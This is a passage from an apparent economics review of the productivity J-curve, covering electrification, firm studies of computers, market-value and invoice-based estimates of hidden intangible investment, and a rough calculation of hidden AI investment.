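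That is a good return for one investment, but it is small next to the national growth in productivity. Manufacturing TFP rose by 76% over the decade, and even a quarter of that growth is about 15%. If every factory had gone from no electricity to full use of it in those ten years and gained 9%, the total would still fall short of the lowest growth-accounting estimate. Only about a quarter of the country's drive capacity actually made the change in that decade.

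There are at least two ways to reconcile the numbers. Damron's records show whether a mill used electricity but not whether it had group or unit drive, so they may miss the change that mattered most in the 1920s. Comparing mills also leaves out any gain they all shared, such as cheaper machinery from electrified suppliers. The growth-accounting studies may instead overstate electricity's contribution, and the mill records aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

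Other countries offer a further test because they adopted the same motors under different conditions. David and Wright find that TFP growth in British manufacturing rose from 0.6% a year before the First World War to 1.9% a year between 1924 and 1937. British factories were about as electrified as American ones by the end of the 1930s, but their TFP growth never came near the American rate of the 1920s. David and Wright suspect that differences in labour relations and schooling were a large part of the reason.

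Ristuccia and Solomou (2002), in *Electricity diffusion and Trend Acceleration in Inter-War Manufacturing Productivity*, compared output per worker in four countries. In Japan it grew by 0.9% a year from 1896 to 1927 and by 3.1% a year over the next 11 years. Growth also sped up in Britain, mainly in the 1930s. In Germany the growth rate barely changed, from 2.7% a year between 1902 and 1913 to 2.8% between 1925 and 1938, and the country never made up the ground it had lost around the war. For the United States, they used a statistical filter to separate the long-run trend from the business cycle. They dated most of the acceleration to between 1906 and 1924, and treated part of the rapid growth of the 1920s as cyclical. If they are right, the break around 1919 was less sudden than it appears in the table above.

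In 2002 Ristuccia and Solomou still thought that electricity explained much of the pattern. They were more sceptical in a later paper that added France, *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?* It found no general productivity boost from electric power. The gains varied so widely between countries and industries that Ristuccia and Solomou saw little use in the idea of a general-purpose technology for predicting growth.

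### Was reorganisation really the obstacle?

Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020) challenge David's explanation most directly, in *Powering Up Productivity*. They reasoned that if factories needed decades to reorganise, the gains should have come late everywhere, even where electricity was cheap from the start, whereas if the obstacle was expensive or unavailable power, the gains in those places should have come early.

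Early power lines could not carry electricity far at a reasonable cost, so cheap power was mostly limited to areas near hydroelectric plants. Fiszbein and colleagues gathered census figures from 1890 to 1940 for 142 industries in 134 urban areas. Within each area, they measured the gap in labour productivity between industries that had used a lot of power in 1890, such as flour milling, and industries that had used little. They then tested whether this gap grew faster in areas within 70 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant. This comparison removes the effects of any advantage an area gave all its industries and any trend an industry followed everywhere. There was no sign of a difference between areas near to and far from the plants in 1880, before factories had electric power.

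By 1900, being near a power plant had raised the productivity of a power-intensive industry by about 4% relative to a less power-intensive one. The figure rose to about 11% by 1920 and stayed there until 1940. When Fiszbein and colleagues ignored location and compared only industries, as most earlier researchers had done, the gains did not appear until 1930. They conclude that the main barrier was expensive or unavailable power rather than the need to reorganise.

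The result for 1920 looks solid, but the one for 1900 is less certain because it relies on a map of the hydroelectric plants that existed in 1912, some of which may not have been running in 1900. When Fiszbein and colleagues used only the 44 plants operating by 1900, the estimates became much noisier and clear gains appeared only by 1920. That weakens the claim that the gains were immediate, though gains by 1920 are still earlier than we would expect from David's account.

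Within ten years of electricity's arrival, the industries that benefited most had reorganised, with more capital per worker, a smaller share of skilled craftsmen and a wider range of occupations. Damron's comparison of mills suggests that reorganisation raised productivity. Mills that ran on electricity alone produced about 11% more per worker than mills without it, while those that combined electricity with steam or water produced only about 1% more, too little to distinguish from zero. This compares different mills at the same time, and the partly electrified ones were much larger, so something other than reorganisation may explain the gap. Damron found no evidence that the gains came from better products or night shifts, and attributes them to the rearrangement of the factory.

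The most plausible reading is that reorganisation affected the size of the gain from electrification more than the length of the wait. Owners waited for affordable power and for old buildings to wear out. Those who then rebuilt the whole factory gained a good deal, and the rebuilding itself took less than 40 years.

Electrification is therefore a rather poor illustration of the strict J-curve, which depends on uncounted investment that is both large and growing fast. In 1899, electricity drove under 5% of factory machinery, so the work of redesigning factories around it can hardly have been large enough to hold down the national productivity figures. The 1910s fit the J-curve better, because the electric share more than doubled, output per hour grew more slowly than in any other decade in the table, and a boom followed. A surge in uncounted training and redesign would produce that sequence,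 but so might a world war, and none of these studies measured the uncounted work. Damron's estimate can't show whether productivity dipped inside the mills either, because it averages all the years after a mill electrified.

### What a few successes can show

Economists study electrification because it succeeded. A technology that was disappointing for 20 years and never improved rarely becomes the subject of a famous article, although its early productivity figures would have looked much like electrification's.

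Suppose that investors get excited about 20 new technologies in a century, and that four of them eventually transform the economy. All four start slowly, but so do 14 of the 16 failures. Before any productivity figures are available, the estimated chance that a new technology will succeed is 20%. If it starts slowly, the chance is four in 18, or about 22%, so a slow start barely changes the estimate. These numbers are invented, but the conclusion holds whenever slow starts are about as common among failures as among successes.

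So the example of electrification shows that weak early figures don't prove a technology is useless, but it gives no reason to expect a boom. David and Wright thought history could show that it was too early to be disappointed in computers, but added that this was "not the same thing as predicting" a surge.

The United States is the usual example of electrification and the most favourable one. Germany's experience with the same motors was much less striking. The length of the American delay is also a poor guide to timing elsewhere. David and Wright note that Britain caught up quickly once it began building a national grid, because a follower can avoid some of the leader's mistakes, and that Japan's age of steam was unusually short. Computers may have shown results even sooner. Crafts (2001), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, applied growth accounting to steam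 in Britain and to electricity and computing in the United States, and found that computing was already making a relatively large contribution to growth before 1995.

A better sign would be one that successful technologies show and failed ones usually lack, and large gains among the best-placed users are a reasonable candidate. Printers adopted motors early because they needed clean and steady power, and by 1900 most of the power in their industry was electric, while motors were still rare in factories generally. Factories near cheap power also did well before the rest of the country, but Fiszbein and colleagues published their evidence for this only in 2020. The evidence available in 1901 was largely testimonials at engineering meetings, which promoters of failed technologies also collect.

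## Firm and industry studies of computers since the 1980s

Computers are a better test case than electric motors for the idea that a technology pays off late because firms first have to reorganise. By the late 1980s, economists could follow hundreds of firms from year to year and see which of them gained. US companies had by then spent billions of dollars on information technology (IT), but analysts could not show that it had done much for national productivity, as Solow complained in 1987.

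The main explanations for this computer paradox led to different predictions. If computers were still too small a part of the economy to matter, their effect would grow as firms bought more of them. If statisticians were failing to measure the benefits, the effect might never appear in the official figures. If firms had to reorganise before computers became useful, the gains would come late and would look too large to have come from the machines alone.

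### Too few computers

Oliner and Sichel (1994), in *Computers and Output Growth Revisited*, thought people had expected too much of computers. In growth accounting, computers' contribution to output growth is their share of income multiplied by the growth rate of their stock. Suppose a country's computers are worth 2% of a year's output. They have to earn a high return because they lose value quickly. Oliner and Sichel (2000), in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, put the necessary return on a personal computer in 1997 at 68% a year, made up of about 4% for normal profit, 30% for depreciation and 34% for the falling price of computers. At that return, the country's computers earn about 1.4% of its income. Even if the stock grows by 20% a year, it adds less than 0.3 percentage points to annual growth.

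Computer hardware contributed about a quarter of a percentage point a year to the growth of business output from 1974 to 1995, when output grew by about 3% a year. The small contribution is not surprising, because although offices had many computers by then, they made up only about 2% of the value of all capital equipment in 1996, according to the newsletter Left Business Observer.

The weak point of this argument is Oliner and Sichel's assumption that every kind of capital earns the same normal return after depreciation and price changes. Their method therefore could not show whether computers earned more. In *Beyond computation*, a review of the evidence, Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt objected to this assumption, arguing that general-purpose technologies usually contribute much more than the amount invested in them times a normal return, because they make other innovations possible.

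Some economists had blamed the productivity slowdown of the 1970s on the time firms needed to learn to use IT, a view Oliner and Sichel called controversial. So few computers were in use then that the training and redesign around them could hardly have slowed a whole economy. The same objection applies to electric motors in 1899.

### Benefits that statisticians missed

The economist Zvi Griliches emphasised measurement problems. Most computers had gone into finance, trade and other services, where statisticians have trouble measuring output. For example, a bank that installs cash machines lets its customers withdraw money at midnight, but that convenience doesn't obviously count as more output.

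Records from inside a firm can show how this happens. In a draft of *Computing Productivity*, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2000) describe a wholesaler, studied by Diewert and Smith, whose TFP grew by more than 9% a quarter after it adopted a computerised inventory system and changed how it handled stock. The firm needed far less stock of each product, but it used the space to carry more products, so its total inventory hardly fell and that figure alone would not have shown the improvement.

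National statistics can miss the value of a wider choice, and Brynjolfsson and Hitt saw this as a reason to study firms. Customers who value it will buy more from the firm that offers it, so the benefit will show up in that firm's sales. But some of those sales may come from competitors, so a study of firms can find a large return on computers when the gain to the country is much smaller.

Mismeasurement of this kind surely existed, but it is not a good explanation for the whole paradox. After 1995, official figures showed rapid productivity growth in wholesale and retail trade, two industries where computers' benefits were thought to be hard to measure.

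### Returns that grew over several years

In the first studies of firms, two groups of researchers examined 60 business units in the early 1980s and found no sign that computers raised output. Later researchers found positive returns in larger samples, but they compared levels of productivity, so they could not rule out that well-run firms simply bought more computers.

Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2003), in the published version of *Computing Productivity*, looked at growth instead, using 527 large US firms from 1987 to 1994. They calculated each firm's TFP growth, leaving computers out of its capital, and tested whether TFP grew faster in firms that had added more computers. They repeated the test for changes over periods of every length from one to seven years.

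Computers accounted for about 1% of the value that these firms produced, so if computers earned only a normal return, a firm with 10% more of them should have produced about 0.1% more. Over one year, that is roughly what happened. Over five to seven years, the contribution was up to five times as large, so each dollar of annual computer costs went with as much as five dollars of extra output.

Brynjolfsson and Hitt concluded that the fivefold long-run return included the return on new procedures, training and other changes that firms had paid for over those years. A return that high on computers alone would be hard to believe, because firms would have rushed to buy more. Spending on research and development did not show the same pattern, so the result probably doesn't just reflect the success of innovative firms.

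Measurement error could also explain part of the rise. If a survey miscounts a firm's computers by 5%, the mistake could swamp the true change over one year but would matter much less over seven. The estimated return would then rise with the interval even if the true return did not. In the draft, Brynjolfsson and Hitt tried a technique that can correct for such errors, although they thought their data for it were far from ideal. The estimates for one to three years went up and those for longer periods stayed about the same, so some of the apparent delay may be due to measurement error.

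The results also do not show the dip the J-curve predicts. On average, these firms earned about a normal return in the first year, though other changes could have hidden a small dip.

### Firms that changed how people worked

The long-run returns suggest that something besides computers contributed to them, but they don't show what it was. *Information Technology, Workplace Organization, and the Demand for Skilled Labor* (Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt, 2002) combined data on large US firms' computers with a survey of how the firms organised work. The survey covered teamwork, employee involvement and who decided the pace and methods of a job.

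Bresnahan and colleagues asked whether computers and a particular style of work were complements, meaning that each is worth more in the presence of the other. In the 1999 version of their paper, they describe this style as one with broader jobs, decisions made lower in the hierarchy and teams that manage themselves. If the two are complements, firms with more of one should tend to have more of the other, and firms with both should produce more than the separate benefits would suggest. They found evidence of both patterns, and found that new products and services belonged to the same cluster of complements.

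*Americans Do IT Better* (Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen, 2012) cites research on how American banks reorganised around computers in the 1980s. Cash machines reduced the need for tellers, while personal computers let ordinary branch staff sell mortgages and insurance, which had been the manager's job. Regional managers could also monitor branches from a distance. Banks then cut many branch managers and changed the jobs of those who remained. A bank that bought the same machines but kept its old job descriptions would have gained much less.

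Bresnahan and colleagues mainly studied why employers wanted more skilled workers, and productivity was a side question. Their comparison does not show whether decentralised work made computers more valuable or whether some unrecorded quality of good firms led to both.

### The same technology under different owners

Bloom and colleagues came closer to separating the effects of computers from those of management. They used data from 1995 to 2003 on more than 11,000 British workplaces owned by American multinationals, other multinationals or British firms with no foreign operations. All of these workplaces could buy the same computers and operated under the same national laws, so if the American-owned ones got more out of IT, the reason could not simply be that the United States is a better place to use it.

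Bloom and colleagues report that doubling the IT stock was associated with 6.3% higher productivity in American-owned workplaces and 4.6% in those of other multinationals. They took these percentages directly from an equation in logarithms. An exact doubling gives about 4.5% and 3.3%, so the American figure is still higher by a similar proportion. The American advantage was clear in industries that use IT heavily, such as wholesale and retail trade, but elsewhere it was too small to distinguish from zero.

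Bloom and colleagues used takeovers to test whether American companies had simply bought the best British workplaces. Before an American takeover, the workplaces got no more from their IT than others that changed hands. There was still no clear difference in the first year afterwards, but two to three years after the takeover their return on IT was higher. Takeovers by other multinationals had no such effect. This is some of the best evidence that reorganisation takes time and then brings gains. However, the sample is small, with only 261 observations from before takeovers, and the change in the return on IT was only marginally significant.

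Bloom and colleagues studied 720 firms in seven European countries to find out what the new owners changed. Interviewers asked managers open questions about how they hired, promoted and rewarded people and what they did about poor performers, and scored the answers without telling the managers. American-owned firms scored higher, and firms with higher scores got more from their computers. Allowing for these scores removed more than half of the American advantage in using IT, and the rest was no longer statistically significant. Scores for other kinds of management, such as setting targets or running the shop floor, had no comparable effect.

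The interviews took place in 2006, at the end of the period they were meant to explain, so the scores may partly reflect changes that IT had already caused. Even so, the evidence from the takeovers and interviews is consistent with the other studies of firms, which found that reorganisation raised the return firms got from the same computer equipment.

### The boom of 1995 to 2004

US productivity growth finally picked up in the mid-1990s. Between 1995 and the end of 1999, businesses also more than quadrupled their annual investment in computers, adjusted for quality and price.

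Oliner and Sichel returned to their calculation and got a very different answer, attributing about two-thirds of the acceleration in productivity between the first and second halves of the decade to IT. Part of this came from firms using more computers, software and communication equipment, and the rest came from computer and chip makers becoming much more efficient. The argument that computers were too few to matter had been reasonable for the 1980s but no longer applied once firms had enough of them.

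Oliner and Sichel's result leaves less room for the J-curve than the timing of the boom suggests. Buying more computers raises output per hour even if nobody reorganises anything, and chip factories can become more efficient without their customers reorganising. Any gains from earlier hidden investment would mostly appear in the third of the acceleration that these two effects do not explain, along with the effects of everything else that changed in the late 1990s. However, Oliner and Sichel assumed a normal return on computers. If reorganisation had made the true return higher, they attributed too little of the boom to the use of IT.

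Europe had access to the same equipment but had no productivity boom. According to Bloom and colleagues, annual growth in output per hour rose in the United States from 1.3% in 1980–1995 to 2.2% in 1995–2006, while in Europe it fell from 2.3% to 1.4%. Productivity growth rose about as much among European makers of computers and chips as among American ones. The difference came mostly from industries that use IT heavily, chiefly wholesale and retail trade and finance. Bloom and colleagues left finance out of their own study, partly because the 2008 crisis made its measured gains look doubtful. They roughly estimated that American management of IT could explain about half of the growth gap.

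Some of the gains in retail came from replacing shops rather than reorganising them. Bloom and colleagues cite work by Lucia Foster and colleagues, who found that almost all the growth in American retail productivity in their sample came from restructuring in which less efficient shops closed. That process can also delay the benefits of a technology, but you could learn little about it from a chain's training budget.

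### How broad were the gains?

In 1999 the economist Robert Gordon argued that productivity had grown tremendously in the industries that make computers, but that there was little evidence of extra growth in the industries that use them, which make up most of the economy. On this view, low prices let users buy more computing and produce more with it, but did not raise their TFP. The J-curve requires users' TFP to rise eventually, because its later gains come from hidden assets users have built.

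The growth in wholesale and retail trade is evidence against the strongest version of Gordon's claim, but his view has held up fairly well for manufacturing. Acemoglu and colleagues compared 387 US manufacturing industries from 1980 to 2009, ranking them by the share of their investment that went into computers. Output per worker grew by roughly an extra 10% per decade in an industry one standard deviation above the average. Almost all of this difference came from the industries that made computers. Among the other 359, the computer-intensive industries gained a lead of at most a few per cent in the late 1990s and had lost all of it by 2009.

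Spending on computers could be a poor guide to the use of robots, computer-controlled machine tools and similar equipment, so Acemoglu and colleagues also ranked 120 industries by their use of 17 advanced technologies. This time the heavy users raised output per worker faster in the 1980s and 1990s, though not after 1999. But in the 1990s their output fell relative to other industries, and output per worker rose only because employment fell further. An industry that finds a cheaper way to make its products should normally sell more of them. Unmeasured improvements in quality could make price-adjusted output look too low, but the unadjusted dollar value of sales fell too.

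Their data can also be used to test whether computers pay off only after a long delay. Industries' computer spending in 1977 and 1982 was the best predictor of their gains in the 1990s, as one would expect if the investment took more than a decade to pay off. If so, industries that spent heavily around 1990 should have gained in the 2000s, but they did not.

Computers paid off well in studies of firms but poorly in a study of industries, and there are three plausible explanations. First, the gains may have depended more on the firm than on the industry. Brynjolfsson and Hitt found that differences between firms mattered more than differences between industries, and warned that industry data would probably miss much of the effect. For example, if half the firms in every industry reorganise well, the industries will look alike. Second, successful firms may have taken business from their competitors,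 so that the industry as a whole gained little. Third, the studies cover different parts of the economy, since Acemoglu and colleagues had no data on shops or wholesalers. Only the second explanation would mean that the firm studies overstate the benefit to the country.

Nobody disputes that the boom was brief. Productivity growth stayed high for several years after companies cut their technology spending in 2001, as the J-curve predicts for a harvest phase, but it slowed again from about the middle of the decade. According to *The Productivity J-Curve from an International Perspective* (Bounfour, Edamura and colleagues, 2026), Gordon later explained the slowdown by arguing that digital technology has improved living standards less than running water, electricity or the car did. A short boom is consistent with the J-curve, because the harvest phase is temporary. But the computer, probably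 the closest precedent for AI, brought the country only about ten years of strong productivity growth after a long wait.

### When did the wait begin?

How long computers took to produce benefits depends on which event one counts from. People who cite computers as a precedent for AI often say it took decades.

| Starting point | Year | Years until the boom began in 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| First commercial computer in the United States | 1951 | 44 |
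| First commercial microprocessor | 1971 | 24 |
| IBM's personal computer | 1981 | 14 |
| Mosaic, the first widely popular web browser | 1993 | 2 |

Brynjolfsson and colleagues place Solow's remark roughly two decades into the age of IT, which implies a start in the late 1960s and a delay of nearly 30 years. But Issues in Science and Technology reports that the quality-adjusted price of computers fell by more than 17% a year between 1975 and 1996. At that rate, a dollar bought about 50 times as much computing in 1996 as in 1975, so a shop owner who did without a computer in 1975 was usually not being slow to reorganise.

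Bloom and colleagues give a similar explanation for the timing of the boom. American firms had long been managed differently, and a 1947 report on American productivity had already attributed their lead to efficient management. Around 1995, IT prices began to fall even faster, which made that style of management more valuable. Price declines slowed again after about 2005, and Bloom and colleagues suggest that this may have ended the boom. If they are right, differences in management help explain which firms and countries gained from computers, but the timing of those gains also depended partly on IT prices.

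The studies of firms give a better idea of how long reorganisation itself takes. British workplaces got more from their IT two to three years after an American takeover, and the returns in Brynjolfsson and Hitt's sample were largest over periods of five to seven years. The sample covered only eight years, so it could not have shown a longer delay. Still, a forecaster can cite computers to justify allowing several years for firms to reorganise around a technology that already works. The longer delays in the table include many years in which computers were still too expensive or too limited for most of the work they later did.

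## Estimates of hidden investment from share prices and company transactions

The studies of computers suggest that firms paid for a lot of training and redesign that nobody recorded. To correct the productivity figures for this, economists need to know how large hidden investment is as a share of total output and how fast it is growing, both of which appear in the J-curve formula. They have tried to infer these numbers from what investors will pay for companies and, more recently, from what companies pay each other.

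### How a share price can reveal a hidden asset

Two hypothetical listed companies each have $100 million of buildings and machines. One has built up $20 million of research and the other $30 million. Investors value them at $140 million and $160 million, counting both shares and debt. The extra $10 million of research goes with an extra $20 million of market value. If investors price companies correctly, the company with more research must also have $10 million more in useful assets that its accounts leave out, such as its staff's knowledge of how to turn a laboratory result into a product.

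With thousands of companies, economists can fit an equation instead of comparing pairs:

$$V = \beta_0 + \beta_1 T + \beta_2 R + \text{error}$$

Here $V$ is a company's market value, $T$ its ordinary assets and $R$ its research capital. The coefficient $\beta_2$ is the intangible multiplier, the market value that goes with each dollar of measured research. If it is 2, the economist assumes that each dollar of research spending comes with a dollar of hidden investment and adds that dollar to output, whereas if it is 1, the economist adds nothing.

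Brynjolfsson and colleagues fitted this equation to nearly 270,000 annual observations of listed US companies from 1962 to 2017. Each dollar of ordinary assets was associated with almost exactly a dollar of market value, as the theory predicts, while each dollar of research was associated with $2.73. Part of the $2.73 seems to reflect other spending, because the figure fell to $1.75 when they also treated part of each company's sales and administrative costs as an asset. Across all their versions of the equation, a dollar of research came with between 50 cents and $1.85 of hidden assets, so one dollar is a reasonable middle estimate.

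Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no similar company data on computers and software, so they borrowed a multiplier from earlier work. In 1997, Brynjolfsson and Yang had used share prices to value the computers of more than 1,000 US firms. In *Intangible Assets*, Hitt, Yang and Brynjolfsson (2002) estimated that each dollar of computers was associated with nearly $12 of market value. The standard error was about $4, so anything from $4 to $20 would fit the data reasonably well. An earlier, more cautious estimate in *Beyond computation* was that the capital associated with computers might be understated "by a factor of five or more". Brynjolfsson and colleagues used a multiplier of 10 for both hardware and software, and repeated the calculation with 5, 3 and 2.

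### What the correction does to American productivity

| Measured asset | Intangible multiplier | Corrected TFP level compared with the official one |
|---|---|---|
| Research | About 2, estimated year by year | 1.6% lower at the end of 2017 |
| Computer hardware | 10, assumed | 3.2% higher at the end of 2016 |
| Software | 10, assumed | 12.4% higher at the start of 2017 |
| All three together | As above | 15.9% higher at the end of 2017 |

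Hidden investment tied to research has hardly distorted official TFP growth, because companies have invested in research so steadily. Hardware has already been through something like a full J-curve. Companies bought computers at a rising rate in the 1990s, then slowed down after the dot-com crash and again in the 2008 recession. Official TFP growth was slightly too high for parts of the two decades before 2017.

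Most of the correction comes from software. In the late 1990s, official figures understated TFP growth by as much as 1.25 percentage points a year, averaged over three years. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no larger understatement for any of the three assets. The gap had shrunk to almost nothing by 2010 but rose to 0.3 points by the end of 2016.

By these estimates, hidden investment surged during the boom that began in 1995. This fits poorly with a popular version of the computer story, in which firms invested during the lean 1970s and 1980s and collected the returns during the boom. Official TFP grew by 1.63% a year from 1995 to 2004, while corrected TFP grew by 2.20%. Some gains from earlier investment were no doubt arriving too, but new hidden investment had a larger effect on measured growth. Measured against its starting level, software was still in the investment phase of its J-curve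 in 2017, more than 20 years after the curve began.

The correction also fails to explain the slowdown that followed. From 2005 to 2017, official TFP grew by only 0.40% a year, 1.23 points less than before. If TFP had kept growing at its earlier pace, US GDP at the end of 2017 would have been about $3.5 trillion higher. The correction adds 0.57 points a year to growth before 2005 but only 0.31 points afterwards, even though companies were still spending heavily on software. Corrected growth therefore fell from 2.20% to 0.71%, a drop of 1.49 points, compared with 1.23 points in the official figures.

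Brynjolfsson and colleagues say this, and note that a multiplier that rose over time would change the result. It would have to rise a great deal to remove the slowdown altogether, because the correction for 2005 to 2017 would have to be 1.80 points a year, nearly six times what they found.

Other economists have tried to measure intangible spending directly, without using share prices. *Intangible Capital, TFP Growth and Green Shoots in New Productivity Data*, by Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, does this for Europe, Japan and the United States, and includes training, branding and organisational change alongside software and research. They think comparisons starting in 1995 exaggerate the American and British slowdowns. Even so, they found that TFP growth weakened after the 2008 financial crisis, although firms kept up their intangible investment. They suspect that useful knowledge now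 spreads less easily between firms, which would be a real loss rather than a measurement error.

The best-known estimates of the J-curve show that a large amount of output can go uncounted, but that this uncounted output did not cause the most important productivity slowdown of recent decades. Both findings bear on whether hidden investment explains weak AI results. A correction that adds 15.9% to the level of productivity does not necessarily explain a particular slowdown, because the 15.9% built up over more than half a century, including years when productivity was not a concern.

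### Is the United States a special case?

Bounfour and colleagues repeated the exercise for listed companies in France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, using data from 2006 to 2020. They estimated a multiplier for software instead of borrowing one, and added organisational capital, which they built up from companies' sales and administrative costs.

Only the United States showed a large understatement of TFP growth. Software alone accounted for up to 1.4 percentage points a year, and all three kinds of intangible asset together accounted for 1.6 points in 2019. The understatement from software stayed below 0.4 points for most of the period in Germany and Britain, and remained close to zero in France and Japan. Britain had a small J-curve in organisational capital, where the understatement reached 0.8 points and became an overstatement after 2018. Bounfour and colleagues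 link the US result to the development of AI and platform businesses there, and consider the faster US productivity growth since 2019 consistent with it.

Some of their multipliers were below one, which would mean that investors valued a dollar of software in some countries at less than a dollar and that hidden investment there was negative. Bounfour and colleagues considered this implausible and replaced the low values with estimates pooled across all five countries, which were above one. Under this lopsided rule, a surprisingly high multiplier counts as evidence of hidden assets, but a surprisingly low one counts as a statistical accident.

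The replacements cannot have produced the American result, though, because the US multipliers for research, software and organisational capital were already above one. They could only raise the estimates of hidden investment in the other four countries, where the understatement was small anyway. Bounfour and colleagues also tried setting the low values to exactly one, and their conclusions held. Their explanation for the flat French and Japanese software results is less convincing, because it relies on multipliers below one, which their own rule should have replaced.

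The software data are a bigger worry. Company accounts in their database do not show software separately, so they multiplied each company's total assets by the average share of software in its industry. Two retailers with the same total assets get the same estimate from this step, even if one has excellent software and the other keeps paper records. A high software multiplier may therefore mean only that investors favoured software-heavy industries, as they did in the United States in the 2010s.

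The American figure changed fairly little between versions of the work. In a draft from December 2024, Bounfour and colleagues put the combined peak at 1.3 points. They had to use simpler regressions because their more elaborate estimates failed the standard statistical tests. For the 2026 version, they adjusted the settings until the elaborate estimates passed, and reported that the simpler ones gave the same results.

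### What else a high share price can mean

Suppose a company spends $1 million on software and another $1 million on training people to use it. The new system makes it hard for customers to leave, so the company can raise its prices, and investors value the extra future profits at $8 million. The company's market value rises by $10 million. An economist who sees $1 million of measured software concludes that the other $9 million is hidden investment and adds it to national output. But only the $1 million of training was hidden investment. The other $8 million comes from the higher prices investors expect customers to pay, and does not correspond to anything produced.

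The J-curve model rules out market power by assuming perfect competition, which is a strong assumption for software. Bontadini and colleagues include temporary monopolies in their model because innovators can usually charge more until others catch up. They point out that the main effect of these monopolies is to raise the price of intangible assets.

Share prices also reflect investors' expectations about the future. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the multiplier on research varied substantially from year to year, and it seems unlikely that the amount of training behind a dollar of research changed that fast. They present their multipliers as descriptions of market prices and do not claim that hidden assets caused the high valuations. Good managers, for example, may buy more software and also run more valuable companies for other reasons.

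In their 2002 study, Brynjolfsson, Hitt and Yang found that computers added disproportionately to market value in companies that combined them with a particular set of organisational changes. This supports the idea of hidden assets, because general enthusiasm for technology shares would not obviously produce that pattern. But it also means that the hidden value depends on what a company does with its computers. A multiplier borrowed from the study, which is an average across its companies, may therefore not apply to software bought in 2015, let alone to AI.

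The estimate depends heavily on the multiplier. If it were 2 instead of 10, each dollar of software would have one dollar of hidden investment behind it instead of nine, and the 12.4% correction for software would shrink to about 1.5%.

The method can miss hidden investment as well as find it where there is none. It detects only assets that rise and fall with something recorded in the accounts. If a small firm takes out a cheap AI subscription and then spends six months reorganising around it, the method will miss most of that work because there is almost no measured investment to multiply. The regressions also exclude most small firms, because they cover only companies with a share price.

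### Evidence from Belgian invoices

Belgian companies must report to the tax authorities how much they sell to each business customer, except for very small amounts. Bijnens, Konings and Putseys (2025), in *Unveiling the J-curve*, used these records to see what firms bought. For example, a bakery's spending on intangible assets is roughly the total that programmers, consultants and training companies report selling to it. This method covers firms of every size and needs no assumption about investors.

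Firms tend to make such purchases in bursts. In slides from May 2025, Bijnens and colleagues define a spike as a year in which a firm's intangible spending, relative to its usual costs, is at least three times its average in other years. About 97,000 of some 200,000 firms had at least one spike between 2002 and 2019. They calculated each firm's TFP twice. The conventional version treats the purchases as supplies that the firm used up, and the corrected version treats them as investment in a lasting asset. They then followed the gap between the two after a firm's first spike and compared it with the gap at firms whose first spike came at least seven years later.

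Conventional TFP was too low by about 3% over seven years, a substantial error given that measured TFP grew by an average of 1% a year. The error was largest among small and young firms and those with little physical capital. For large firms, the estimates in the slides are too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Spikes in spending on buildings, vehicles and machines produced no such error, which suggests that the method does not create one whenever a firm spends a lot.

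Part of the result is arithmetic, because counting a purchase as investment always raises corrected output above conventional output in the year of the purchase. Whether the correction is right depends on whether the purchase later helps the firm produce more. The Belgian evidence for this is an estimate of how output varies with different inputs. An extra euro of intangible capital went with about 98 cents of extra output a year, compared with 16 cents for physical capital. As with the very high returns on computers, the return on intangibles looks almost implausibly high, because firms should have rushed to buy more.

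A Dutch study raises the same doubt. *Intangible Investment, Labour Composition and Productivity* (Bettendorf, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) also examined spikes in intangible investment, using data on all Dutch non-financial firms from 2006 to 2019. It looked at what happened to output and productivity, rather than comparing two ways of calculating TFP. The investments appeared to have little or no effect. This was work in progress, but if the result holds up, much of the spending bought nothing that lasted, and accountants were right to treat it as a cost.

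The invoices are also an imperfect record of investment. The list of suppliers in the May 2025 slides includes industry codes for travel agencies and spas, under the heading of entertainment and artistic originals, though Bijnens and colleagues also ran checks with other definitions. The more important problem is that invoices leave out work firms do themselves. They add survey data on in-house research, but if ten accountants spend a year writing checklists and training their colleagues, that work does not appear in the tax records.

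Firm-level dips need not add up to a national one. In *Superstar firms, intangibles, and productivity mismeasurement*, an earlier version of the project, Bijnens, Konings and Putseys (2024) concluded that ignoring intangible assets made Belgian productivity growth look too high, because growth in hidden capital, mostly at the top 5% of firms, was counted as growth in efficiency. This can be true alongside the seemingly opposite 2025 result because a single firm's spending may triple in a year, while purchases across the whole country rose from €8 billion in 2002 to almost €17.5 billion in 2019, or less than 5% a year. At that pace, the error from leaving hidden capital out of inputs can easily exceed the error from leaving new investment out of output. A national J-curve requires many firms to increase their investment sharply at about the same time.

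### How much growth could AI investment be hiding?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues made a rough calculation of how much hidden AI investment would match the shortfall in US GDP in 2017. GDP had grown by 2.72% a year from 2000 to 2007 but by only 2.17% from 2010 to 2017. The difference of 0.55 points was worth $107 billion in 2017. Companies had invested $26 billion to $39 billion in AI in 2016, so hidden investment would match the shortfall if each measured dollar came with $2.70 to $4.10 of hidden spending, an intangible multiplier of 3.7 to 5.1. The researchers thought this was "not implausible" compared with the multiplier of nearly 12 for computers, but they doubted that AI explained much of the shortfall in earlier years.

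The calculation is too generous because it compares a shortfall in growth with a level of investment. Only a rise in hidden investment lowers measured growth, so hiding 0.55 percentage points of growth in 2017 would have taken about $107 billion more hidden investment than in 2016. Measured AI investment had roughly quadrupled in three years, rising by about $7 billion to $10 billion a year. Each of those extra dollars would have needed $11 to $16 of hidden investment. Counting the measured dollar itself, that is a multiplier of 12 to 17, which is at or above the central estimate for computers.

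AI investment is now far larger, but totals depend heavily on whether they include data centres, chips and subscriptions. The table below therefore uses a round figure for measured AI investment of 1% of US output, or about $300 billion a year. The other assumptions are that ordinary capital grows by 3% a year, measured TFP grows by 1% a year, and hidden AI investment grows as fast as measured AI investment. The results scale roughly with the starting figure, so using 2% instead would roughly double them.

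| Intangible multiplier | Hidden AI investment, as a share of measured output | TFP growth missed if AI investment grows by 30% a year | TFP growth missed if AI investment stops growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 0.26 points | −0.04 points |
| 3 | 2% | 0.51 points | −0.08 points |
| 5 | 4% | 1.00 point | −0.15 points |
| 10 | 9% | 2.15 points | −0.33 points |

Estimates of hidden AI investment vary about eightfold with the choice of multiplier, from a modest correction to a dominant feature of the American economy. A negative figure means that official growth is too high. The figures in the growth column are probably too high as well, because the working formula overstates missing growth when a new kind of hidden asset is growing quickly.

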